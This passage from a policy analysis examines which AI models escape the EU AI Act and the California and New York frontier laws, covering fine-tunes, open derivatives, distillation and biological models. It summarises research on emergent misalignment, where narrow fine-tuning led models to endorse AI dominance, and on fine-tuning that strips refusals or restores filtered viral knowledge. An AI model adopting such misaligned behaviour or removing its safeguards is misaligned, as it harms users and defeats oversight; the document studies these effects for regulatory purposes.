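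Both states also set a threshold for annual revenue, so only developers with more than $500 million have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as a way to direct the duties at the largest AI companies.

SB 53 has no rebuttable presumption, so a developer above the law's threshold cannot gain an exemption by showing that its model is harmless. Nor can any official designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Instead, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

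The definition of a foundation model is not on that list. The review could lead to a lower compute threshold, but nobody has to consider whether the law should cover a powerful model trained on narrow data. This gap is odd because the first catastrophic risk listed in the law is expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Lawmakers would therefore have to act again to end the exemption.

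New York's RAISE Act once had a clause that dealt with part of this problem. The version signed in December 2025 also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the clause applied if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. A compute threshold alone can miss such models because the smaller model gains abilities from another developer's training run.

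In March 2026 New York replaced that version with one that has no distillation clause. Suppose a company spends $20 million and 10^25 operations on distilling a frontier model into a smaller one. The smaller model would have counted as a frontier model under the December text. It would not count under the text that takes effect on 1 January 2027, because it has only a tenth of the required compute. Cooley presents the change as part of aligning the two states' laws, which makes compliance simpler for companies that operate in both. The firm mentions no finding that distilled models pose less risk.

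The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. California's law has no such exemptions. Both laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out most lawful military use. But they are stricter than the EU's rules on internal use. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own frontier models inside the company, even if they never release them, and normally send the state a summary every three months.

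From 2028, the New York office that administers the law will also report each year on any changes it recommends. It can recommend changes to any part of the law, so it could propose restoring the distillation clause or adding specialised models.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In March 2026 the White House was urging it to override state AI laws, according to Cooley. Both state laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them. A federal definition could also affect California's law, SB 53, without overriding it, because the state must follow such a definition in its yearly review as far as it fits the law's purposes.

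### An export rule that exempted open weights

An earlier federal rule, issued by the US Commerce Department in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It explicitly exempted open-weight models, however capable, because the department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

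The exemption made practical sense because an export licence cannot control a file that anyone can already copy. But the department's judgement about risks and benefits could go out of date as open models improved, and no test result for an open model would have ended the exemption automatically. A developer could also have avoided the licence by publishing the weights, which would spread them further than any single export.

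### Five categories that fall outside

The table lists the main categories of model that these laws exclude, wholly or partly. Where lawmakers did not state a reason for an exclusion, the table gives the most likely one.

| Category | Clause that leaves it out | Ground | Measurement that can bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes | EU guidelines: no duties for the modifier unless the change uses more than a third of the original compute. California and New York: "frontier developer" probably excludes modifiers who use less than the threshold | Most changes are small, and the original developer already has duties | Compute used by the modifier |
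| Open derivatives | As for fine-tunes; the EU also waives some paperwork for open-source models | Openness supports research and provides transparency | Compute used by the modifier; in the EU, a finding of systemic risk ends the waiver |
| Biological models | EU: "significant generality". California and New York: "foundation model" | None specific to biology; the laws are aimed at general models | Evidence of generality, but not of biological risk |
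| Research models | EU: exclusions for scientific research and for work before release. New York: universities and Empire AI | Freedom to do research; little public exposure before release | None; in the EU, release or other non-research use can end the exemption |
| Military models | EU: systems used exclusively for defence or national security. California and New York: risks from lawful federal activity | National security belongs to other authorities and other law | None; in the EU, civilian use ends the exemption |

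The exclusions for research and military use are the easiest to find because the EU Act lists them. No clause in any of these laws explicitly exempts biological models, so a reader finds that exemption only by checking a particular model against the definitions. However, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had set a separate compute threshold for models trained on biological data.

The last column mostly lists compute, generality and events such as a release. Tests of what a model can do appear only in the EU's rules on systemic risk, which apply only to general-purpose models. For the other categories, even strong evidence that a model is dangerous has no effect on whether these duties apply.

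### The case for bright lines

Much of this is deliberate, for good reasons. Developers need to know which rules will apply before they spend tens of millions of euros on training. They can estimate compute in advance, but nobody can test for dangerous capabilities until there is a model to test, and the results depend partly on the testers' skill. The European Commission says one purpose of its guidelines is legal certainty. California's yearly review must likewise aim for definitions that developers can apply early and easily, and that outsiders can verify.

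Bright lines are also easy to apply, and they let regulators focus on the largest developers. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu cited an estimate that 11 providers worldwide had models above 10^25 FLOP. A regulator can get to know 11 companies well. If everyone who fine-tuned a model to answer customers' emails had to file a risk assessment, the same officials would spend their time on thousands of harmless cases and might miss the few that mattered. Small companies would bear much of the cost, which California's legislature explicitly wanted to avoid.

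These arguments support the compute thresholds better than the generality condition. An engineer can calculate FLOP, but whether a model shows "significant generality" is a matter of judgement, so that condition makes the law less certain. Concern for small companies also doesn't explain why a firm that can afford 4 × 10^24 FLOP should have no duties because its model generates protein sequences instead of text.

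Compute thresholds have a different weakness, because they become outdated as developers learn to train models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 could be matched in 2026 with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. The Commission could lower the threshold, but that would also cover models that pose little risk. It could instead designate the new model, but it would need evidence of what the model can do, and the Act doesn't require developers below the threshold to test for systemic risk.

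## Testing the exemptions for fine-tuned models and open derivatives

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually has no duties for the result under the EU AI Act, because the Act places the duties for general-purpose models on the "provider" and the company usually doesn't count as one. This exemption rests on the assumption that fine-tuning changes too little to matter, or that the original developer has already assessed what a modified version might do.

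### The one-third rule

Under the Act, a modified general-purpose model can count as a new model, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission's July guidelines (2025) say that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if its generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. As an indicative criterion, the Commission expects a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

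For many large language models, developers can estimate compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is one third of that, 2.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning the whole model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the threshold. The table covers other amounts of training. Its costs are based on $2 an hour for a chip running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

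| Training of the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the line | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 300% | $7.1 million |
| The one-third line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 100% | $2.4 million |
| Very large specialist fine-tune | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 2% | $47,000 |
| Large fine-tune | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.02% | $470 |
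| Small fine-tune | 2 million | 8.4 × 10^17 | 0.00004% | $1 |

The number of parameters cancels out, so a modifier who retrains the whole model reaches the threshold with a third as many tokens as the original developer used. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed one would have been easier to cross with a large model than with a small one on the same training data.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it doesn't. The lower figure is 1/63 of the threshold in the example, so a developer that keeps training details secret can make the rule much stricter for its customers.

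A modifier above the threshold must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but these duties cover only the new training. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks.

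The European Commission expects companies or people who modify a model to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Its guidelines describe the rule as mainly forward-looking, since few modifications may currently use enough compute to trigger it. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no changes to this rule among those in the Digital Omnibus.

Some large modifications can still avoid the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines do not specify whether a modifier's successive changes add up. The same question arises when a model passes from one company to the next. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the version they receive, the last version has used 2.2 times the original training compute, but none of the three has exceeded the threshold.

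Another gap affects models trained with compute just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But the second company added less than a third of the original compute, so by the indicative criterion it is not the provider of the modified model. Unless the Commission finds the change significant on other grounds, nobody has the systemic-risk duties for that model.

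### Broad changes from a little training

The Commission chose its threshold because it expects this much training to change a model significantly. It offers no experimental evidence that less training would fail to do so.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues described an effect now called emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour broadly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence. A model fine-tuned only on insecure computer code could endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny. Other researchers found the effect in several families of models, and also after training on bad medical, financial or risk-taking advice.

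Askin and colleagues tested how far such changes spread. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and wrote 4,100 harmful training examples for each of the 12 combinations. They fine-tuned open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one combination at a time, then tested them on all 12 and on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for being safe, truthful and helpful but above 50 for coherence.

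The harmful behaviour spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. A model that learned to tutor badly in one subject also tutored badly in the others, while its behaviour on other kinds of request changed less. A company that fine-tunes a model to give medical advice should therefore also test its financial advice.

If the 4,100 training examples averaged 500 tokens each, one pass through them would come to about 2 million tokens, as in the last row of the table. To cover runs that small, the Commission would have to lower its threshold by a factor of more than two million. The threshold would then also cover almost every harmless fine-tune, so changing the one-third figure can't solve this problem.

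The researchers deliberately trained on harmful data, which most companies don't do. Their results show that a broad change needs very little compute, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning causes one. The damage was also easy to undo, since further training on good examples from almost any of the 12 combinations brought the misaligned share close to zero.

The number of parameters that a modifier changes is not a reliable guide either. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. With larger adapters, the model wrote more insecure code, but the change stayed closer to the subject of the training. The misaligned share of its coherent prose answers fell from 15.8% with the smallest adapter to 3.1% with the largest.

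Distillation creates a different difficulty. Askin and colleagues took two copies of a model, made one misaligned through harmful training, and used it as a teacher to train the other, the student, on harmless prompts. The student became misaligned even when it wrote all the training text itself and the teacher only scored its words. The training data affected how misaligned the student became, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most.

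Modifiers above the threshold must publish a summary of their training data, but the summary might not reveal this problem. The name of the teacher model would be more useful. The EU guidelines also exclude the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total, so a modifier can draw on the abilities of a model that took a great deal of compute to train while counting only a small training run.

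There is less evidence about gains in ability. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, which argued that developers can improve models significantly without expensive retraining. It also cites several studies in which further training weakened or removed a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally.

### A worst-case test by the original developer

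Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a skilled attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but could spend at least a million dollars on further training. At $2 per GPU-hour, a million dollars buys about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the threshold in the 70-billion-parameter example.

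The team trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and compared both with existing models. The biology version scored substantially higher on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused requests and could use a web browser. It scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and led by one point on the other. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

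Cybersecurity training on 264 hacking exercises had almost no effect. Scores on the hardest held-out set rose only within the margin of error, and no model completed any task in simulated computer networks without hints. The original model had not been refusing these tasks, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which the specialist training did not correct.

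The effect of the training therefore depended on what had limited the original model, which compute does not measure. Regulators have reason to be concerned by the biology result, but the cybersecurity result is a reason for restraint.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the modified versions stayed below the company's "High" level of risk, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, but it based its conclusion on tests of modified versions.

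Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and that a better-equipped attacker might add knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. They also acknowledge that they did not give the competing open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated those models. They warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to what is already available, because a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous model without any single release seeming important. Open-weight models have improved since August 2025, so the reassuring result does not apply to newer ones.

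### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could also compare the original and modified models directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do this.

One method scores each model in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

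distance = |A1 − B1| + |A2 − B2| + |A3 − B3| + |A4 − B4|

A is the original model and B is the modified one. Suppose one company's fine-tuning raises all four scores by 0.2, while another's raises a single score by 0.7. Summing the changes gives distances of 0.8 and 0.7, so the first model counts as more altered. If the regulator used only the largest single change, the distances would be 0.2 and 0.7, and the second model would count as more altered. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum, partly because the distances from successive modifications add up as long as each score keeps moving in the same direction, which would help when several companies alter a model in turn.

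The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, since two models with the same score can make different mistakes. It corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose both models get 80% of the answers right, with four options per question. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on just over 1%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they agree on 85%, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35, or about 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

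Pacchiardi and colleagues favour comparing broad abilities, because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their range. This comparison is reasonable for deciding whether a model is new, but less so for judging risk. A model could become much better at one dangerous task while its broad scores barely changed. An emergently misaligned model might also be as capable as before but more inclined to give harmful answers. The researchers suggest measuring such inclinations too, but leave the method for future work.

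It sets no threshold for either measure, calling that a policy choice. It explains how researchers could test a stand-in that is easier to measure, such as compute. They would take one common method of modification, vary the amount, measure how much the model's behaviour changes, and set a threshold only if the amount predicts the change. Adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so a large compute requirement may be a better guide to new abilities than to lost caution.

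### What the open-source exemption waives

The AI Act has a separate exemption for open-source models, which applies to original developers and to modifiers who become providers. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal much about either.

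To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It may require people to credit the original developer or to share modified versions on similar terms. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires companies with many users to get extra permission. Developers may sell optional services, but they can't make access to the model depend on buying them or on watching advertisements.

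The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Developers may also verify users' identities, provided they don't discriminate unfairly. Developers can therefore keep some control without losing the exemption, although it is unclear how much. Orrick advises them to carefully check any restriction they add.

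One reason for the exemption is that open models support research and economic growth. Another is that publishing the weights and related information already provides a high level of transparency, but this justifies only part of the exemption. The waived technical documentation would describe how the developer tested the model and what the tests found, and the developer doesn't have to publish either with the weights. Outsiders can test an open model themselves, but no one is required to.

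The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, because the Commission does not consider an open licence enough reason to waive the duties in that case. This limit is sensible because openness can replace some paperwork, but it does not reduce what a dangerous model can do, and a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Below that level, a developer's duties depend partly on the licence. A developer that releases the 70-billion-parameter model for research only must write the full documentation. It doesn't have to if it releases the same weights under a free licence, even though far more people may then use and modify them.

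### How many derivatives there are

Open derivatives are hard to count. Williams and colleagues describe the people and companies who modify models as numerous, diverse and rapidly growing in number, ranging from individuals to large corporations, but don't count them. Modifiers below the one-third threshold don't have to notify anyone, so the AI Act produces no figure for how many derivatives exist or how many come with safety documentation.

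The origins of open derivatives are no easier to trace. A qualifying licence may require people to credit the original developer, but unless it also requires modified versions to carry similar terms, people can distribute them under different ones, including closed ones. Without that requirement, a company could add its own training to an open derivative and sell the result as a closed product. Its customers may learn which original model the product came from, but not who altered that model in between or what data they used, whereas Drax must at least record which mill made its wood pellets.

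Without these figures, nobody can calculate what share of derivatives is harmful. But a regulator could learn a lot by testing a random sample of the most downloaded ones.

### The case for leaving modifiers out

Most fine-tuning is probably harmless, and a safety assessment could cost far more than the fine-tuning itself. If a basic set of tests cost $5,000, that would be more than ten times the computing cost of training the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens.

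Small developers would find this hardest. Williams and colleagues warn that direct regulation could stifle innovation, and that modifiers may lack the access or information they would need to assess the original model properly. The original developer knows the model better and usually has more money. According to Mayer Brown, the EU's recent Omnibus extended existing exemptions for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones.

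Open weights also help outsiders find problems. Askin and colleagues could run their experiments because Llama, Qwen and OLMo models were available to download and retrain. If developers stopped publishing weights for fear of legal duties, researchers would know less about how fine-tuning affects safety.

These arguments justify exempting ordinary modifiers, but they are weaker for a company that trains a capable model on data about dangerous subjects, even if it spends little on computing. Williams and colleagues suggest a middle course in which governments issue voluntary guidance first, make original developers reduce the risks from later modification, and prepare targeted duties for modifiers who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

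### Whether anyone has assessed the risk upstream

The claim that the original developer has already assessed the risk holds only if a record of the assessment exists and covers the case in question. The same condition applies to the claim that wood's carbon is counted in the forest. The table lists who has duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

| Original model | Original developer's duties | Modifier below the one-third line | Modifier above the line |
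|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, no systemic risk | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | None | The same, for the modification only |
| Open-source, no systemic risk | Copyright policy, data summary | None | The same for the new data, if the modified model is also open-source |
| Systemic risk, open or closed | All of these, plus testing, risk reduction and incident reports | None | All of these, with paperwork limited to the modification |

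The Act does not require anyone to test models without systemic risk for dangerous capabilities. The 70-billion-parameter model falls in this group because its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. If its developer publishes it under a free licence and another company fine-tunes it on a billion tokens, neither company has to assess what the new version can do. This is similar to wood from a country with no target for its land sector, except that such a country usually still reports its forest carbon.

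A model with systemic risk must have an assessment, but that assessment might not cover a later modification. The Commission argues that the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how modifications above the threshold will change systemic risk, which implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones. The experiments on emergent misalignment make this doubtful, because tiny amounts of training had effects that surprised specialists. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for predicting the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

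In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning made models misaligned to different degrees on different questions. Measurements taken inside the original model before fine-tuning could help predict which questions would be affected. These measurements could help the original developer choose what to test, but they would not be a guarantee.

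The original developer may never learn that its model was modified. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the developer remains responsible for modifications below the threshold, but the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the developer anything. The firm advises developers to demand reports and audit rights in their contracts. Such terms are harder to impose on an open-source model, because the developer could lose its exemption by adding too many restrictions. Who is responsible remains unsettled, because responsibility may shift to a modifier who sells the model under its own name, according to the Commission's general guide to EU product law.

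Upstream assessment works better when customers fine-tune a closed model on its developer's servers, because the developer can inspect the training data, test the result and withdraw access. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may help determine who counts as the modifier in such cases.

OpenAI's worst-case study comes closest to a proper entry in the forest accounts, because it tested the kind of modification the company feared. It covered only biology and cybersecurity, for one model at one date. A developer who relies on the study when turning the model into a medical chatbot would still have to find out whether fine-tuning had made the chatbot's advice worse.

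The comparison with forests also has a limit. Surveyors measure a forest again after the harvest, so a national inventory eventually includes the loss even if nobody predicted it. An upstream assessment is a forecast that the original developer makes before the modification, and any mistake in it will go uncorrected unless somebody tests the modified model.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

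If a model's safeguards lasted through later training, the original assessment would remain a fair guide to its derivatives. Developers are trying to achieve this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) argues that filtering dangerous material out of a model's initial training data can build in safeguards that resist tampering. Even if its refusals are removed, the model can't reveal what it never learned, so an attacker must teach it the missing knowledge.

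OpenAI's experience suggests that mild filtering is not enough. For gpt-oss's training, it filtered out hazardous material and also roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets. The halving had no substantial effect. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. Wallace and colleagues think further releases will probably need new methods, including ones that prevent people from training a model for certain tasks.

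A developer who claims to have a durable safeguard could report how much further training it takes to undo it. That amount would have to be large to support the one-third rule. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a safeguard that withstood only the first ten billion tokens of hostile training would fail at one five-hundredth of the threshold for treating the person who broke it as the model's provider.

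## Testing the exemption for biological models

A company that fine-tunes a general model starts with a model the law already covers. Biological models, by contrast, mostly fall outside the model rules of the EU, California and New York, because those rules target general models. Lawmakers gave no reason specific to biology, so there is no stated premise to check. The most likely unstated premise is that a model with a narrow task can do little harm.

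### What models of DNA and proteins do

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written as the letters A, C, G and T. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its model Evo 2 to predict the next letter in real DNA. The training data contained about 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025). The model can process about a million letters at once.

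Such predictions have medical uses. Suppose the model gives the usual letter at one point in a human gene a probability of 0.6, and a patient's different letter a probability of 0.003. Researchers can score the mutation as

score = ln(probability of the patient's letter / probability of the usual letter)

which is ln(0.003 / 0.6), or about −5.3. A strongly negative score suggests that living things have rarely tolerated such a change, so a geneticist might investigate that mutation first. The model can also generate new DNA by choosing one likely letter after another.

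Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chains fold into shapes that largely determine what the proteins do. The US company EvolutionaryScale trained its model ESM3 to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences and of descriptions of their shape and function. Many other tools do a single job, such as predicting a protein's shape from its sequence or proposing a sequence that would fold into a given shape.

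Smith, Rose and colleagues describe biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. This narrowness, which puts the tools outside the EU's definition, is debatable. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, puts Evo 2 and ESM3 in its "general-purpose" category. But both models fail the EU's indicative test because they don't generate language, images or video.

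### Evo 2 and ESM3 against the compute thresholds

The earlier formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, also gives a rough figure for Evo 2 if each DNA letter counts as one token:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The table compares this with other models and with two thresholds: the 10^23 FLOP that a 2023 US executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the EU's 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk. The last row is hypothetical, and the token count for ESM3 is calculated from its compute.

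| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^23 | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2,200% | 22% |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | About 1.7 trillion | About 10^24 | 1,000% | 10% |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 100% | 1% |
| Small model of viral mutations | 100 million | 10 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 0.006% | 0.00006% |

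President Biden's order set a general threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to Longterm Wiki, a thousand times the threshold for biological models. Developers whose models exceeded either threshold had to tell the government about their training, security measures and safety test results. Both large models in the table easily exceeded the biological threshold.

The order lasted 15 months, until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (notes to the US Code, CustomsMobile). EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in June 2024, while the order was in force, but the Arc Institute released Evo 2 a month after the revocation. In a second order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

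AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* lists the broader policies that followed in 2025, including an AI Action Plan in July and an order on a national policy framework in December. Neither sets a compute threshold for biological models. The plan's main measure on biology would have institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders and customers. The California and New York laws have no separate threshold for biology either.

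The 10^23 threshold fitted biology better than the general one, but it still measured inputs. Epoch AI considers the quantity and quality of data a more important constraint on biological models than compute, and thinks compute may matter even less for misuse. Reported training compute for these models ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, so most of that range lies below the threshold. In separate trend data, Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised tools. A compute threshold therefore tends to pick out the broadest biological models, which may not be the most hazardous.

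OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* offers some evidence on the other side. It describes GPT-4b micro, a small model related to OpenAI's chatbot models and trained on proteins. Larger models and data sets gave predictable improvements on protein benchmarks, much as they do for text. But OpenAI adds that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a model with a better score may not be more useful in a laboratory.

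The order's wording left another gap. Its biological category covered models trained primarily on "biological sequence data", but the most widely used training set in Epoch AI's survey is the Protein Data Bank, a collection of three-dimensional structures. A developer could have argued that a model trained on structures fell outside that category and was instead subject to the 10^26 threshold, which no biological model has approached.

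### Rating tools by what they can do

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, tried to rate the hazard directly in their Global Risk Index. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools and rated 13 Red, meaning high concern. Several of the 13 have functions such as predicting mutations in dangerous viruses. They rated another 15 Amber, meaning each needs a follow-up assessment. The other 29, just over half, got neither rating.

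According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, the index is based on a tool's capability for misuse, its maturity and its availability. Two equally capable tools can therefore differ in risk if anyone can download one while the developer of the other vets its users. A legal definition based on generality does not account for this difference and gives developers no reason to restrict access.

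The index is a structured judgement about published tools, and people could reasonably score the same tool differently. It also does not name the finalists, as Manlangit and colleagues point out, so outsiders cannot check a rating. The secrecy is understandable, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them. But it also makes the index hard to use in law, because a developer could not contest an unpublished rating.

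The 57 tools were chosen for being advanced, so the 23% rated Red is not an estimate for biological models as a whole. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static, which is a problem because researchers publish new tools every week. It is building an observatory that will use software to find new tools and sort them for expert review. Developers will get a calculator for rating their own models, but RAND says a result will not count as a safety certificate.

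### How many have safeguards

Epoch AI's survey covers far more models in less depth. Its researchers searched academic databases for models released since September 2024 and found about 34,000 candidate papers. They used language models to discard irrelevant papers and extract details from the rest, which left 1,196 models. The researchers reviewed 72 notable models by hand and also checked every entry that reported a safeguard. An earlier count by Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, covered just over 360 models.

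Of the 1,196 models surveyed, 3.2% had a documented safeguard, such as filtered training data or limits on who can use the model. This overstates the figure for biological models, because the survey also includes 22 of the most advanced general language models. The published percentages imply that about 21 of those 22 had safeguards, compared with 17 of the other 1,174 models, or 1.4%. About a dozen of the 1,174 had a documented risk assessment before release.

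These numbers don't show how many models lack a safeguard they need. A tool that helps design a cancer drug may need none, and nearly half the models are for protein engineering or small-molecule design. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards work. Its search also missed most models that drug companies keep private, and any safeguard that a paper didn't mention.

Almost every developer of a leading language model tests for biological risk and adds safeguards, and the law requires several of them to assess such risks. Universities produce most biological models, and few academic groups have the staff to do the same. The difference probably comes more from money and public attention than from a finding that biological models are safe.

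### Leaving out the dangerous data

As a precaution, the Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans out of Evo 2's training data, and EvolutionaryScale similarly filtered the data for the open version of ESM3. If the effect of such filtering lasts, it could justify an exemption even after the developer has published the weights.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models, tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Its researchers trained the model further on related viruses, and in less than an hour on one chip it regained the ability that the exclusion should have removed. An hour at half the chip's peak speed is 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 1/56,000 of the model's original training compute.

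The researchers also examined the model before any further training. They used a probe, a simple statistical model that makes predictions from another model's internal values, and found signals related to the excluded viruses, so the model had some of the knowledge from the start. The two experiments show that the exclusion was weak, but they took place on computers and do not show that anyone could use the model to make a working virus.

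Results from *ViroBench* (2026), a benchmark of DNA models on viral genomes, are less alarming. In one task, models generated short stretches of viral genes, which the researchers compared with the real sequences. The basic versions of Evo 2 with 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters matched 26.9%, 27.1% and 27.2% of the letters. Random guessing among the four DNA letters would match about 25%. The largest model was trained with about 22 times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter model but did hardly any better.

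Matching DNA letters is a strict test, because several DNA sequences can produce the same protein. The low scores could also reflect the difficulty of the task more than the missing data. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the virus data and compare the results.

*We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* explains why exclusion might fail. Living things share ancestors, so a model may learn about one organism from the DNA of its relatives. If dangerous abilities come mainly from data on dangerous organisms, governments could restrict a small amount of data and leave most research alone. But if a model can learn those abilities from distant relatives, restricting viral data would achieve little. Scale AI's result suggests that models can learn them from close relatives, but it doesn't show whether they can learn them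 from distant ones.

Data exclusion is therefore a poor basis for exempting an open-weight model unless someone has tried to undo it by training the model on the missing material. It is more useful when the developer keeps the weights and can refuse such training.

### GPT-6 and the line between general and biological models

In November 2026 general language models took over part of the work of specialized biological models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6 models can design proteins using reasoning and ordinary computer code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five human proteins. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

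*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one target accounted for 18 of the 35 hits and another for only one. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, but a specialist model supplied the amino-acid sequences and two others selected the candidates for testing. In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 rewrote parts of existing antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 variants of one group still bound their target.

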